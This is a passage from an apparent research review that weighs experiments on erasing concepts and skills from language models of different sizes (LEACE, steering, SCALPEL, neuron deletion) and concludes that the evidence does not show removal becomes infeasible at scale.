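The closest thing to a controlled size comparison is the concept-scrubbing experiment in *LEACE*, which applies the same edit to models of several sizes in two families. The table shows each model's error in predicting text, in bits per byte.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace deleted | Part of speech erased | Extra error compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
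| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 1.18 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 1.34 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 1.80 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 1.53 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.57 |

The largest of the three LLaMA models went from best to worst after the edit. The Pythia models show no steady trend, but the two larger ones lost more than the two smaller ones. Deleting a random subspace, by contrast, made Pythia 160M worse by 0.09 bits and the larger Pythia models worse by 0.02 or less. One would expect this if random directions overlap less in wider spaces but learned directions don't.

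These results only moderately support the view that removal gets harder in larger models. Larger models have more layers, so scrubbing edits them more times. The trend also depends on the method. With the older erasure method, which did more collateral damage, the extra error in LLaMA did not rise steadily with size (2.55, 2.60 and 2.54). Three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which scores 2.66. The edit has broken those models, so comparing them by size means little. Part of speech is also probably more important for predicting the next word than difficulty is for solving a problem.

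*Written Once, Read Differently*, by contrast, found that the damage did not follow model size. Deleting the direction that carries the influence of a model's earlier answers raised perplexity by 15% in Qwen3-0.6B, 86% in Qwen3-1.7B, 44% in Qwen3-4B and 81% in Qwen3-32B, and leaving the first token unedited prevented nearly all of this increase. In the worst-hit model, Gemma-2-27B, the variance of activations along the deleted direction was 63 times the average for a direction, compared with 2 to 23 times in the other instruction-tuned models. Researchers can measure this variance before editing a model, and it may predict the damage better than the number of parameters does.

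Models of the same size can also differ widely. Dawes and colleagues' chat model lost far more answers than their reasoning model, although both have 14 billion parameters.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers used Auto Steer, a commercial tool that finds internal features linked to a requested style and changes their values. They requested 14 styles, such as "humorous" or "professional", while the models answered 171 questions from MMLU. A language model judged how well each answer matched the style.

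| Model | Accuracy, no style request | Accuracy, style requested in the prompt | Accuracy, steering | Gain in style score from steering (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 0.56 |
| Llama 70B | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 0.48 |

Steering lowered the smaller model's score by 18 percentage points and the larger model's by 12, for a similar change in style. This is the opposite of what one would expect if interventions got harder with size. But Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength and note that this may explain the difference. The two models also come from different Llama releases, 3.1 and 3.3. Steering added a style and removed nothing, so the result provides little evidence about erasure at either size.

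### Separating whole skills

Work on removing skills shows how much the method can matter. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) edits the model's weights instead of its activations. It trains a small rank-2 addition to each weight matrix, whose output can vary along only two directions. Training pushed the model to give right and wrong answers equal probability on one skill, while a penalty kept the additions from affecting ordinary text.

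In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this lowered accuracy on five target skills by 20 to 43 percentage points. The average score on a broader set of skills was 0.50 before the edit and between 0.47 and 0.50 afterwards. Fu and colleagues then removed common-sense reasoning from six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters:

| Model | Change in accuracy on common-sense reasoning (points) | Change in broader score |
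|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −36 | −0.03 |
| Gemma3-2B | −13 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | −10 | 0.00 |
| Ministral-8B | −38 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | −28 | +0.01 |
| GLM-4-9B | −15 | 0.00 |

The results show no visible trend with model size, but they would be unlikely to show one because the models come from six families and each skill's test set has only 20 to 40 questions. A change of 10 points is therefore only two to four answers. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the main comparison gives a drop of 21 points on the same skill, not 36. The edits weakened the skills but may not have deleted them, since a model can rank answers badly while still holding the relevant information.

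Fu and colleagues show that an edit can spare other abilities when it is explicitly trained to do so. One could similarly train an edit to hide difficulty while penalizing any loss of accuracy. If that worked, it would show that a model can solve problems without a readable difficulty signal, but the original model might still have relied on that signal, because the training might have introduced a substitute for it.

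In their narrow-AI study, Michaud and colleagues checked more carefully whether a skill was gone. They trained small networks on two families of tasks that involve deciding whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. They then deleted as many of the neurons that mattered least for one family as they could while still being able to restore performance on that family with a little extra training. Extra training often restored some performance on the other family too, so the deletion hadn't separated the skills, although in other networks it had. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed and also varied with width, but the researchers don't report whether the skills were easier or harder to separate in wider networks.

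They also changed the outcome by training a network further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that favored using fewer neurons. After that, they could no longer restore the other skill. Wybitul and colleagues likewise reduced the side effects of unlearning by changing how they trained their models. So size alone doesn't determine entanglement, but these results depend on changing the training and don't show whether one can clean up an existing model.

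Michaud and colleagues deleted components from Llama-3.2-1B and then retrained it on Python code. Deleting random components worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, so the skill evidently wasn't confined to a few neurons they could identify. A clean direction could still exist, because one direction in activation space can draw on every neuron in a layer.

### Infeasible, or not yet shown to be feasible

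None of these deletion experiments used a frontier model. The largest model in them was Qwen3-32B, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama was used only in the steering study. In a 2024 study cited by Sprejer and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, to reduce social bias. The steering had unpredictable side effects and made the text less coherent at extreme strengths. However, they didn't remove anything from the model, which is now well behind the frontier. Companies may have run ablations on newer models without publishing the results.

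To show that size makes removal harder, researchers would have to erase difficulty from several sizes of one model family, using more problems to fit the erasure in wider models, and find that larger models lose more accuracy beyond what control edits cause. The choice of test problems also matters. Suppose a small model solves 20% of a problem set and a large one 90%, and both lose 5 percentage points. The small model has lost a quarter of its correct answers and the large one an eighteenth. Testing each model on problems it solves about half the time would make the losses easier to compare, but the two models would then face different problems.

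This evidence falls well short of showing that removal is infeasible in large models. The limit of 1 − r² is the nearest thing to an impossibility result, but it concerns linear readouts rather than accuracy, and it applies equally to small models. Nobody has yet shown a clean removal of difficulty in large or small models.
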